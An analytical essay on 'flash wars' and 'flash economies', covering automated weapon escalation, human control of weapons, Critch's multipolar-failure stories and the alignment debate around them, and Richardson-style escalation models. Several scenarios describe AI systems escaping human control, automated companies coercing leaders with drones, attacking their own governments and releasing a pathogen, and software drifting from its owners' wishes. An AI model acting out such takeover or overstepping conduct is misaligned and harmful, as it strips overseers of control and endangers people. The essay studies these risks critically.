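# Flash wars and flash economies: machine-speed escalation and the tools for stopping it

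## What a flash war is and the terms needed to discuss it

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems on rival sides escalate faster than human commanders can intervene. The systems may be weapons, programs that attack and defend computer networks, or software that advises officers. Writers on military technology took the name from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped drive the US stock market down by nearly 10 percent within minutes.

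In a hypothetical flash war, two states keep automated air defences along a disputed border. A patrol drone from one side drifts over the line in a strong wind, and the radar of an air-defence battery on the other side locks on to it. The drone's software treats the lock as preparation to fire and jams the radar. The battery's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack, so it shoots the drone down and switches the neighbouring batteries to automatic fire. On the drone's side, the loss triggers the launch of missiles that home in on radars. Perhaps forty seconds have passed, and nobody at either headquarters has yet read the first alert about a drone slightly off course.

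Every machine in this story worked as its designers intended. Each rule probably looked sensible to the people who wrote it, but they could not test it against the other side's rules because rival militaries do not show each other their software.

### Where the term comes from

The comparison between trading and robots at war is older than the flash crash. In *Autonomy Without Intelligence?*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2009) pointed out that military robots still worked at human speed. When a Reaper drone detected a possible target, its controllers might take as much as a minute to decide whether to shoot, which is millions of idle cycles for a computer. Competition between trading firms had already removed most such delays from finance.

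The earliest known uses of the phrase "flash war" date from April 2015, when diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Two people at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used it that week. One was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, lists Scharre among the three experts who opened the technical discussion on 13 April. In the talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre moves from the flash crash to weapons that might interact just as unpredictably, and asks governments to work out "rules of the road" before that happens.

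The other was Alexander Velez-Green (2015), a research intern, in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. That essay gives a more everyday example of the same feedback. Two booksellers on Amazon let software price a textbook on fly genetics. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's, and the other always set its price at 0.9983 times the first one's, so each full round raised the price by about 27 percent. At that rate, a copy that began at $50 would pass $23.6 million in 55 rounds, roughly the price the real copy reached.

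Scharre did the most to spread the term. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argued that competition pushes militaries to act faster, that acting faster requires automation, and that automation speeds up the pace again, until an unexpected interaction or a hack could set off a flash war. He also noted that the market analogy is limited, because regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange but war has no arbiter to call "time out". All of Part IV of his 2018 book *Army of None*, titled "Flash War", covers the subject, with chapters on an arms race in speed, autonomy in cyberspace and the rise of intelligent machines.

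In a 2018 talk on the book, transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, Scharre called a flash war between physical machines "probably not that plausible". Robots might well start shooting at each other, but ships and vehicles are limited by the laws of physics, so people could begin to react. Scharre worried more about cyberspace, where exchanges take milliseconds. By that standard, the border story may not fully qualify as a flash war, because missiles take time to fly and an alert officer might stop the exchange after the first few launches.

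Two related terms, "battlefield singularity" and "hyperwar", describe a condition that warfare as a whole might reach. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre credited "some Chinese scholars" with the idea of a battlefield singularity, a tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control and large-scale war is left to machines. American discussions often call this hyperwar. Scharre thought it could take several decades. A flash war is a single event that could come much sooner, since it needs only a few automated systems on each side and a crisis to set them off.

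### The systems that shorten decision time

Decision time is the time between a warning and the last moment when a response can be chosen or stopped. Autonomous weapons, automated cyber systems and decision aids all shorten it in different ways.

An autonomous weapon searches for, selects and attacks targets on its own once a person has activated it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, can circle over a wide area for up to two and a half hours and dive on any enemy radar it detects, including radars its operators didn't know about. An ordinary homing missile does not qualify, because a person picks its target before launch. At least 30 countries also have defensive systems with an automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm a human crew. Weapons like these remove the pause in which a person would otherwise approve each shot. They can also shorten the time in which someone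 can call off the attack. If an enemy jams the radio link to an armed drone, or the weapon never had a link, nobody can call off the attack after launch.

Automated cyber defences work faster still. Velez-Green described a loop between two countries that both "hack back", meaning that their defences trace an intrusion and attack its source. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's defences strike A's systems without waiting for orders, and A's defences respond. As the attacks increase, they cross preset thresholds that widen the retaliation to new networks, turning espionage into a cyber war. Noticing the problem early may not be enough for officials to end it, because each side would prefer that both stop, but whichever stops alone leaves itself open to attack. Velez-Green acknowledged that hacking back was not US policy and was very hard to do. Velez-Green used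 the scenario to make an argument about incentives and did not estimate how likely such a loop is.

Decision aids are the least obvious case. A decision aid is software that recommends targets, assessments or courses of action to a person who decides. Decision time can shrink even if that person approves every action. If software cuts the planning of a strike from an hour to two minutes, the commander can strike 58 minutes sooner, and the opponent has that much less time to act. This gives the opponent a reason to rely on software too. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, described the dilemma of facing rivals whose machines decide badly but faster.

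Human approval is also a weaker check when it has to come quickly. Scharre noted that human-computer teams had beaten humans or computers playing chess alone, but that in fast games, with 30 to 60 seconds a move, the human added nothing and could do harm. A short story by three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), describes an extreme case. American and Chinese leaders themselves authorise a limited nuclear exchange. Afterwards nobody is sure what caused it, but historians are confident that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

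A milder case has already occurred. In the spring of 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war", which may be an overstatement. The chatbot did not control any weapons, but people were preparing to act on its output.

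Decision aids can also give leaders more time to think. Leaders warned of a nuclear attack have only minutes to respond, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that software that distinguished real launches from false alarms sooner would leave more of those minutes for thought. The effect of a decision aid therefore depends a good deal on whether commanders use the time it saves to check its recommendation or to move first.

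### Human control

Engineers and officers classify human control by a person's place in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, it continues unless a person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it has started.

US forces have used all but the last of these in air defence. Their C-RAM guns, which protect bases from rockets and mortars, track incoming rounds automatically but fire only after an operator presses a button. The Aegis system on US warships has an automatic mode in which it launches missiles by itself, but the crew can abort. The Harpy, once launched, operates with humans almost out of the loop.

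These labels fit particular tasks better than whole machines. A drone may steer itself with no human involvement and still need permission to fire, so calling it "autonomous" is unclear unless the task is specified. The labels can also overstate how much control a supervisor has. An officer with two seconds to veto a launch has little practical ability to stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, on the ground that the supervision was too limited to matter.

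Scharre's 2016 report offers a more useful measure called damage potential, which is the harm a system could do after it starts to go wrong and before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. Damage potential is low for a toaster, even one left unsupervised all day. It is much higher for a missile battery that repeats the same mistake every ten seconds, and higher still for a fleet of batteries running the same faulty software. Requiring a person to approve each shot keeps one error from turning into many, provided that the person actually checks.

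### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can come about in quite different ways.

In deliberate escalation, a government chooses to take a step that it knows the other side will see as escalatory. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine on Cuba to pressure Moscow into removing its missiles from the island.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with deliberate acts, but the side that takes them does not expect the other side to see them as escalatory. NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 nearly caused it. Scharre recounts that some Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a surprise attack. If the Soviets had launched a strike in response, NATO would have escalated inadvertently.

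Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody in authority intended. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery falsely detected a missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that in its current mode this was an order to fire. The battery fired and killed a US Navy pilot. The war did not widen because the pilot was on the same side, but it might have if the aircraft had belonged to a neutral neighbouring country.

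Automation makes these categories harder to distinguish. In the border story, the drone crossed the line by accident, but officials had deliberately approved every rule it triggered, perhaps months earlier and with some other situation in mind. Most of the danger is arguably inadvertent, in that people choose the rules without foreseeing how the resulting actions will appear on an opponent's sensors.

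Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears attack, so a frightened government has less reason to shoot. Nuclear-armed states have relied on submarines and mobile launchers for this, because an enemy cannot find them all at once and they could strike back. Klare (2018), in a review of *Army of None*, highlights Scharre's concern that AI-guided drones might one day track these submarines and launchers. Even if the drones worked poorly, a government that believed its missiles were about to become targets would have a reason to use them while it could, and its rival, expecting this, would have a reason to fire first. Unlike such a war, a flash war can start without leaders seeing any advantage in striking first, though governments that feel pressure to do so are also more likely to hand decisions to machines.

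### The flash economy and the state of the evidence

A flash economy is an economy of automated firms that forms and escapes human control within months, as in a story the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021. Critch grouped it with flash wars because competition between automated systems causes the loss of control in both, although in a flash economy there may be no single moment when anyone attacks or breaks a rule.

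No flash war between states is on record as of early December 2026, but some of the ingredients are. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that were beyond their operators' control and used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians running for shelter. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The attack came more than four years into the war, and the account describes no automated Ukrainian system responding to the drones, so there was no spiral between machines.

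Everyone who writes about flash wars therefore argues from indirect evidence. Stories can describe a chain of events in detail, but they don't show how probable it is. Mathematical models show which conditions make a spiral grow or die away, given assumptions that may not hold. War games and survey experiments record what people and language models choose when the stakes are imaginary. Automated weapons, warning systems and cyber agents have a real history of errors and near misses, though most of the errors involved a machine on only one side. Financial markets come closest to a direct test, since rival algorithms have interacted there at full speed many times, under a regulator with the power to stop them. Hotlines between governments also have a long record, but nearly all of it comes from crises that moved slowly enough for people to use them.

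## The published stories of flash wars and flash economies compared

The two kinds of story first appeared together in a post by Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful AI systems, or their owners, coexist and none dominates. Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, wanted to describe how humanity could die out through AI without any single person or machine being the cause. Every story in the post therefore ends in extinction, though a flash war could end far less severely.

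### One flash war, told twice

Country A develops AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, and Country B does the same. Each hopes to deter the other, since a rival that expects to be detected has less reason to attack. Critch gives two versions of the story from this starting point.

In Flash War v.1a, humans are out of the loop. Each country sets its detection system to answer any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. Country A's system malfunctions and registers an attack that nobody has made. Its weapons launch, Country B's system presumably detects this real attack, and the war kills everyone.

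In Flash War v.1b, humans are in the loop. Each country appoints one or more people to watch the system's output, and publicly instructs them to answer a perceived attack with the same annihilation. Country A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information. The team follows its instructions, and the war again kills everyone.

Critch blames the practice of deterring major threats with major threats, which both versions share, rather than the absence of a human, since both versions end the same way. Critch grants that these wars could also be called accidents, and more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a faulty detector can destroy the world only if governments have already arranged for its output to trigger annihilation.

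This is right about the two versions as written, but the ending of version 1b depends on the assumption that the delegates do as they are told. A delegate who doubts the warning and waits for a second sensor breaks the chain. Governments can't easily advertise that discretion, because a threat deters less if an officer might decline to carry it out. This is presumably why the instructions in the story are public. So the human check fails here for a different reason from the one that worried Scharre, because the delegates' orders leave them nothing to decide even if they have enough time to think.

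Neither version has much escalation, either. The countries go from peace to annihilation in one step, without the exchange of growing blows in the border story. Critch gives no times for any of it. He says a slow war leaves more chances for somebody to make peace, so extinction might be more likely in a flash war, but he also describes a slow war that ends in extinction. In that war, each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots to hunt the other's citizens and leaders until nobody is left.

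### The flash economy, from day 1 to year two

Critch's economic stories are about a "Production Web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another and eventually need nothing from companies outside it. The fast version, v.1d, is the flash economy.

On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. To encourage its use, the company also gives away software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that hold money and make contracts without a human manager. The DAOs search the web for businesses that could profit from dealing with each other, introduce them by email, and take a cut in GasCoin. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

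Better bargaining earns more GasCoin, so most DAOs buy computing power from human companies and experiment with new methods. By day 90 many can predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market, and infer private information. One sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100 some DAO-run sites begin leaking true facts about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company that benefit the companies and their customers. Hardly anyone notices how much of the economy now passes through DAOs, except well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers. Within six months the DAOs have started building mines and large, well-defended factories.

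In the second half of the year, a rich DAO buys control of major real estate companies and hires about 100,000 carpenters, who work with robots to build 10,000 free houses a day. By the end of month 12, robots have replaced many of the carpenters, on generous terms, and 100,000 houses go up each day. Robotic farms provide free food. Homeowners whose property has lost value receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses, which discourages them from asking for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments are slow to coordinate against the DAOs because, unlike a pandemic, they seem beneficial.

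At the start of year two, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed state to give up its weapons. Lethal drones have visited some of the leaders to pressure them. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes around six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. If the materials never ran out, one factory would become roughly 60 million in ten days. The three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting. Over some months people come to agree that this economy is not serving them, but by then they depend on it and cannot shut it down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually disappear.

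The story's pace is very uneven. For most of the first year, events move at about the speed of a successful technology business, slow enough for a parliament to meet many times. Only the self-copying factories grow at anything like the speed of a flash war. The beginning of the story fits the idea of flash-economy drift, in which nobody attacks or breaks a rule at any single moment. The end fits less well, because sending armed drones to visit heads of state is plainly a threat. But most of the loss of control has already happened by then, because the DAOs have their factories, their farms and a grateful public.

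### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch uses both kinds of story to introduce the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to run its course whichever people or machines carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member.

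The flash war stories differ in whether software (v.1a) or people (v.1b) make the decision to retaliate. Critch varies the economy stories much more. Besides the flash economy, there are three slow Production Web stories, all of which end the same way as the fast one. In one, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and in another the order is reversed. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their new customers, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies are spending and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow or fall behind.

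A process of this kind needs something to bring it back on course after a disturbance, which Critch calls a control loop. In the flash economy, the loop is competitive pressure to produce, since a company that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Critch doesn't describe a loop for the flash war, but presumably a country that softens its threats looks weaker than its rival and soon has a reason to harden them again. The strength of such loops is a question for formal models of feedback.

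One can work on the agents, by building more accurate detectors or giving every company's software a strong preference for human survival. One can also work on the process, by reducing competitive pressure or changing the terms on which the parties deal with each other. Critch considers both necessary and thinks technical researchers have neglected the process. If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down a single DAO in the flash economy would achieve little, because another would take over its business.

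That inference depends on companies always making the most efficient change available. A reviewer on the same forum thought nearly all the scenarios relied on this assumption and found it unconvincing. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel. The reviewer still considered the post among the most important written on the subject, and expected that more work on the scenarios could fill most of these gaps.

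### Red lines and robots

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains a later pair of stories. "Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto.

In their war story, robots make mining, manufacturing and farming cheap at home, so countries need each other less and trade becomes a weaker tool of diplomacy. Militaries replace soldiers with drones, and governments defend this by arguing that drone-on-drone fighting kills fewer people. Human operators command the drones at first, but as the fleets grow to tens of millions, AI systems take over almost all control.

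The drones' software contains "red lines" that trigger an automatic attack when another state crosses them. During negotiations, leaders tighten these rules to look tough. The rules cover little at first, but the counterattacks they prescribe are excessive. When one side's drones cross a line, the other side's drones respond, and that response crosses a deeper line on the first side, which triggers a larger attack. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult and fear that voters will think them weak. More automated conflicts break out, and the machines keep fighting even as the people they belong to die.

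This is much closer to the border story than either of the 2021 wars, since each automatic response triggers the next. It also adds a political mechanism that the earlier versions lack. The opening exchanges happen too fast for the leaders to follow. Later, the leaders have time to see what is happening and want to reverse it, but they fail, partly because they are trapped by their own publics. Strictly speaking, those later stages are not a flash war.

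In the economic story, businesses hand most of their correspondence to language models by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, and some jurisdictions grant them legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons who pledge their earnings to charity. Robots soon do most of the producing and consuming, and humans become a minority of customers and voters. Farmland then earns more from solar panels than from crops, so panels replace the crops. The world abandons agriculture, and within a few years most people have died of starvation or other side effects.

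Critch and Tsimerman classify the red-lines war as intentional omnicide by states and the robot economy as unintentional omnicide. Nobody in the war wants to kill everyone, but Critch and Tsimerman call it intentional by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them. By this reasoning, an intent to kill some people makes the whole outcome intentional.

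The distinction between intentional and unintentional killing is less clear than this suggests. The governments in the war story adopted drones partly to spare lives, and a rule that sends drones against drones need not be intended to kill anyone. Much of that war is inadvertent escalation, as in the border story. In the "unintentional" story, machines kill humans who protest violently. The distinction is still useful for assigning responsibility, because someone in each government approved the red lines, whereas no one in the robot economy approved a policy of starving people.

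### War and economy side by side

| | Flash War v.1a and v.1b | Red-lines war | Flash economy | Robot economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | False alarm in one country's detection system | Drones cross a hard-coded boundary | New currency and free bargaining software | Spread of language models and cheap robots |
| Tempo | No times given; probably minutes to hours | Fast first exchanges; total length not given | About six months to take hold, more than a year to the end | Several years |
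| Who gains on the way | Nobody, once it starts | Leaders who look tough beforehand | Nearly everyone, for about a year | Businesses, many households, the robots |
| When anyone sounds an alarm | At the very start, and wrongly | After the fighting begins | Some officials within the first year; the public in year two | During the debates over robot rights; protests once food runs short |
| What could be reversed | The standing threats, before the malfunction | The red lines, at a political price | Most of it in the early months | Laws on robot rights and ownership, while humans hold a majority |
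| Two identifiable sides? | Yes | Yes, in each conflict | No | Not until humans protest |

Tempo matters less than it first appears. In Flash War v.1a, everybody would want to stop the war if they understood what was happening, but they don't have time. In the flash economy, people have months, but the ones who could object are receiving free houses. Speeding up the officials would help in the flash war. In the flash economy, it would help only if they also had a reason to act, and the public would have to give up some real benefits because of a forecast.

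The flash war begins with an alarm, and everyone would have survived if the people or machines receiving it had ignored it. The flash economy has no comparable event, and its early signs (more deals, lower prices, a new kind of broker) look like those of an ordinary boom. An official who wanted to raise the alarm on day 100 would have trouble saying which company had done what to whom. Critch makes a similar point about the slow Production Web, where cheap goods make it hard to prove harm under antitrust law.

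A flash war is also easier to deal with than a flash economy because it has two sides. Country A can call Country B, if there is anyone to call and time to do it, and each government can order its forces to stand down. The DAOs in a flash economy are not at war with anyone, and none of them can negotiate for the others. Crisis tools built for pairs of governments therefore might not be able to stop a flash economy.

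A flash economy can develop opposing sides later on. In another of the 2025 stories, robotics companies become able to defend themselves, and foreign spy drones intrude on one company's facilities. The company destroys the drones and, without its own government's permission, attacks the drone facilities of the country that sent them. When its government sends law enforcement, the company responds with a covert cyberattack, and the government then uses military force. The precedent alarms other companies, and civil wars break out in many countries. One company eventually releases a lethal pathogen, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has, and most humans die. The story starts with the growth of an industry and ends in a war with recognisable attacks and counterattacks, so a real case might not fit in a single column of the table.

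### Would loyal companies abandon their owners?

In the comments under the 2021 post, several readers rejected the economic stories over the question of alignment, which here means the extent to which an AI system tries to do what its owner wants. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, because the management software and the DAOs weren't serving the people who used them. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, developed the objection at length.

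Christiano accepted that competition makes companies produce and invest a great deal, but argued that it doesn't determine who benefits. A company whose software was aligned with its shareholders would also automate everything, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals. It would then give the shareholders what they wanted, including food and breathable air. If oxygen were running short, an aligned system would put as much effort into securing it as into building factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to the board.

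A possible answer is that companies that spend anything on people will lose to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was real but far too slow. Suppose the average owner saves 99 percent and one owner saves only 95 percent. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Under the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller. The share falls to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, of its original size, a loss of roughly a third.

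Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that small shortfalls add up. A system that is right 99.99 percent of the time has practically no chance of making a million decisions without an error. Critch also described how owners might let the shortfall grow. An automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The software warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

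Christiano saw software that keeps a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what its members really want as a textbook case of misalignment, so part of the dispute is about terminology. The two also disagreed about why the companies devoted to production would win. Critch suggested that they would cooperate unusually well because they share a simple goal. Christiano asked for an example. He questioned why, if the American and Chinese widget industries both wanted more widgets, an American company would give its methods to a Chinese one, when it would do worse than a company that sold its methods. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less where both gained, and then planned a further post to sort out the confusion.

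Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about the stories as written. Critch states in them that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, so the misalignment is there from the start. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, similarly trace the flash economy to systems that successfully pursue a badly chosen goal, roughly "maximise production and exchange". But Christiano's objection still needs to address the motive in the boardroom example, where owners who can see that their software is imperfect may still loosen their control of it because their competitors are doing so. Another commenter, summarising the post for a newsletter, judged that the story is plausible only with both failures, and Critch agreed.

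### Does the same objection hold for armies?

The argument applies only partly to flash wars. A loyal company can compete hard and still hand its owners the proceeds, but two loyal armies can't both give their governments what they want if each government wants to prevail over the other. In Flash War v.1a, the software is loyal, since it retaliates against a perceived attack as each country told it to. The failure is in the detector and in the order itself. Christiano conceded in the same exchange that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining, and named war between blocs as one of the most obvious ways competition could do harm.

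The researcher Carl Shulman had a different argument, that software competent enough to run a war should also be able to forecast one. If it is honest with its own government, it will warn of the danger. Only a handful of powers would need to agree, and each would have an overwhelming motive to do so, as they had for avoiding nuclear war. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

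Another commenter responded with a new flash war scenario, in which leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are worse at strategy than everyone believes. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments to their leaders and sincerely advise that these are the safest course. Something trips the commitments, and the war moves too fast to call off, or the leaders decide that taking back control midway would be more dangerous still. Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see the software do well in many other fields and assume it was equally good at strategy, and rivalry would discourage them from checking.

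So the objection weakens the flash war story less than the flash economy story. A flash war requires poor judgment, either by the software or by the people who decide to rely on it, and that is easier to imagine in a military setting than in most others. Rival forces keep their rules secret, so even very capable software might forecast badly how the other side's machines will respond. Shulman's argument is strongest for nuclear launch, where leaders know what is at stake and have reason to keep the decision for themselves. A government might hand over control of border drones or cyber defences without asking for such a forecast, because each delegated decision looks minor.

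### Coherent stories and likely ones

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent. Flash War v.1b describes a coherent case in which a flash war happens despite a person in the loop, and this one counterexample refutes the idea that putting a person in the loop is enough to prevent one. The red-lines story likewise shows that a series of limited rules can add up to an unlimited war without anyone planning it. Stories also make their assumptions easier to challenge. Critch described the company in enough detail that Christiano could ask what a particular chief executive would do at a particular meeting.

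None of this shows how often such events would happen. Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose, for illustration, that the flash economy requires six successive developments, each with a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have occurred. The whole sequence then has about a 12 percent chance of happening. Critch could fairly reply that robust agent-agnostic processes are meant to address this objection. On that view, if many different sequences lead to the same outcome, one should add up their probabilities, and the failure of any one sequence matters little.

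But Critch wrote all the sequences to end in the same place, so their shared ending is not evidence that the world would end up there. It would be just as easy to write a Flash War v.1c in which Country A's delegates look at the screen, decide that the attack makes no sense, and wait. In response to Shulman's argument, Critch compared the risks, putting the chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humans died out at 10 percent or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at about 3 percent. Critch added that both figures had fallen considerably over the previous three years, because researchers could discuss such outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. These estimates are one informed person's judgments and don't come from the stories.

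## Models of how speed and feedback drive escalation

Suppose two automated forces exchange strikes, each k times as strong as the one before, and every reply takes 2 seconds. If a commander needs 5 minutes to grasp the situation and order a halt, the forces will have made 150 replies by then. If k is 1.2, the last reply would be 1.2^150, or about 7.5 × 10^11, times as strong as the opening strike. No military could deliver that, so the exchange grows until the weapons run out. If the opening strike is a single missile and each side has 1,000, the side that struck first runs out after about 64 seconds. If k is 0.9, the exchange dies away. The 150th reply is about a seven-millionth as strong as the opening strike, and the total strength of all strikes from both sides never exceeds ten times that of the first.

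If each reply took ten minutes instead of two seconds, the commander could stop even the growing exchange before the first reply. Slower replies give people time to intervene, though whether they need to depends on k.

If the two sides have different ratios, the product of the two determines whether the exchange grows or fades. If one side answers at 1.5 times and the other at 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the violence by 0.9 and the exchange fades. A restrained side can therefore hold back an aggressive one, but its restraint may not be enough. In Velez-Green's bookselling example, one program slightly undercut the other every time, yet the price soared because the other program's markup was much larger than the discount.

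Officers partly choose k when they write a weapon's rules. A battery that only shoots down intruding drones has a low k, which rises if it also fires on their launch sites. In a real exchange, k would probably change, since a growing clash may trigger new rules to pull back or to attack with everything.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race includes restraint as well as reaction. It consists of two equations, as Smith explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020):

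dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of countries A and B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms. (This k is a rate of reaction, not the ratio in the exchange of blows.) The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms A has, the more their cost discourages it from adding to them. The constant g is A's grievance, which makes A arm even if B has no weapons. The constants l, b and h play the same roles for B.

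The arms race is in balance when both rates are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). Suppose that A then adds one extra unit of arms. B increases its own arms until fatigue offsets its reaction, at l/b units above the balance. A reacts in the same way, by k/a units for each of B's extra units, so A's original unit comes back as kl/ab units. If that fraction is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the countries return to balance. The condition for stability is therefore ab > kl, and kl/ab corresponds to the product of the two ratios in the exchange of blows.

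The standard method for such equations gives the same answer. Disturbances grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are negative exactly when ab > kl. The grievances g and h don't appear in this condition, so they affect how heavily armed the countries are at equilibrium but cannot make a stable rivalry unstable.

In this model, automation that sped up reaction and restraint equally would not make a stable rivalry unstable, as some made-up numbers show. Let the restraint rates a and b be 0.5 per year and the reaction rates k and l be 0.4 per year. Then ab is 0.25, kl is 0.16 and the rivalry is stable. If k and l rise to 0.6, kl becomes 0.36 and arms eventually grow by about 10 percent a year, doubling every seven years. Now suppose that all four rates apply per minute instead of per year. Arms in the unstable rivalry double every seven minutes,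 but the stable rivalry remains stable because ab and kl have grown by the same factor.

Automation may well not speed up reaction and restraint equally. Software can react to every radar contact, including ones that an officer would ignore, and this raises k and l. Better sensors could lower them by identifying stray drones correctly. Restraint comes from expense, casualties and public weariness, so cheap weapons without crews probably reduce a and b. Faster weapons also don't make parliaments and treasuries work faster. Automation has no obvious effect on long-standing grievances, though a false alarm resembles a sudden jump in g or h, whose effect fades if ab > kl and grows if not. The danger is that software reacts quickly while restraint still depends on slow political decisions. Engineers could counter this by building restraint into the software too, for example by capping the number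 of shots a battery may fire in an hour.

Adding a third country makes stability harder. Smith notes that three rivals can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival. Any two of them are stable because the product of their fatigues, 1, is greater than the product of their reactions, 0.36. With all three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction is 1.2. Their arms grow without limit because this exceeds the fatigue of 1.

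Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, extend Richardson's model rather than using game theory. In their version, countries respond to arms levels as they stood some time ago. Even when ab > kl, the balance then survives only if the delay is shorter than

π/(4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)], where D = ab − kl.

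For the stable rivalry above, the limit is about 21 months, a third of the limit a researcher calculated in 1978. Beyond 21 months, the countries may settle into repeated cycles of arming and détente if hostility levels off as arsenals grow, or a small shock may set off runaway growth if hostility accelerates.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that slow decisions are dangerous, but the danger in their model comes from late restraint, so their result does not necessarily favour automation. The delay in their equations affects each country's restraint as well as its reaction to the rival. If restraint acted at once and only the reaction lagged, ab > kl would guarantee stability however long the delay. Restraint is also late in a flash war, because the commander responds more slowly than the rest of the system.

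### Schelling's fear of surprise attack

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asked whether two rational opponents who did stop to think could still reason their way into a war that neither wanted. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

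In a simple version, a country loses 100 if it absorbs a first strike, 60 if it strikes first (since the enemy will still do some damage) and nothing if it waits and is not attacked. If the country puts the chance of an attack at p, it loses 100p on average by waiting and 60 by striking, so it does better to strike once p is above 0.6.

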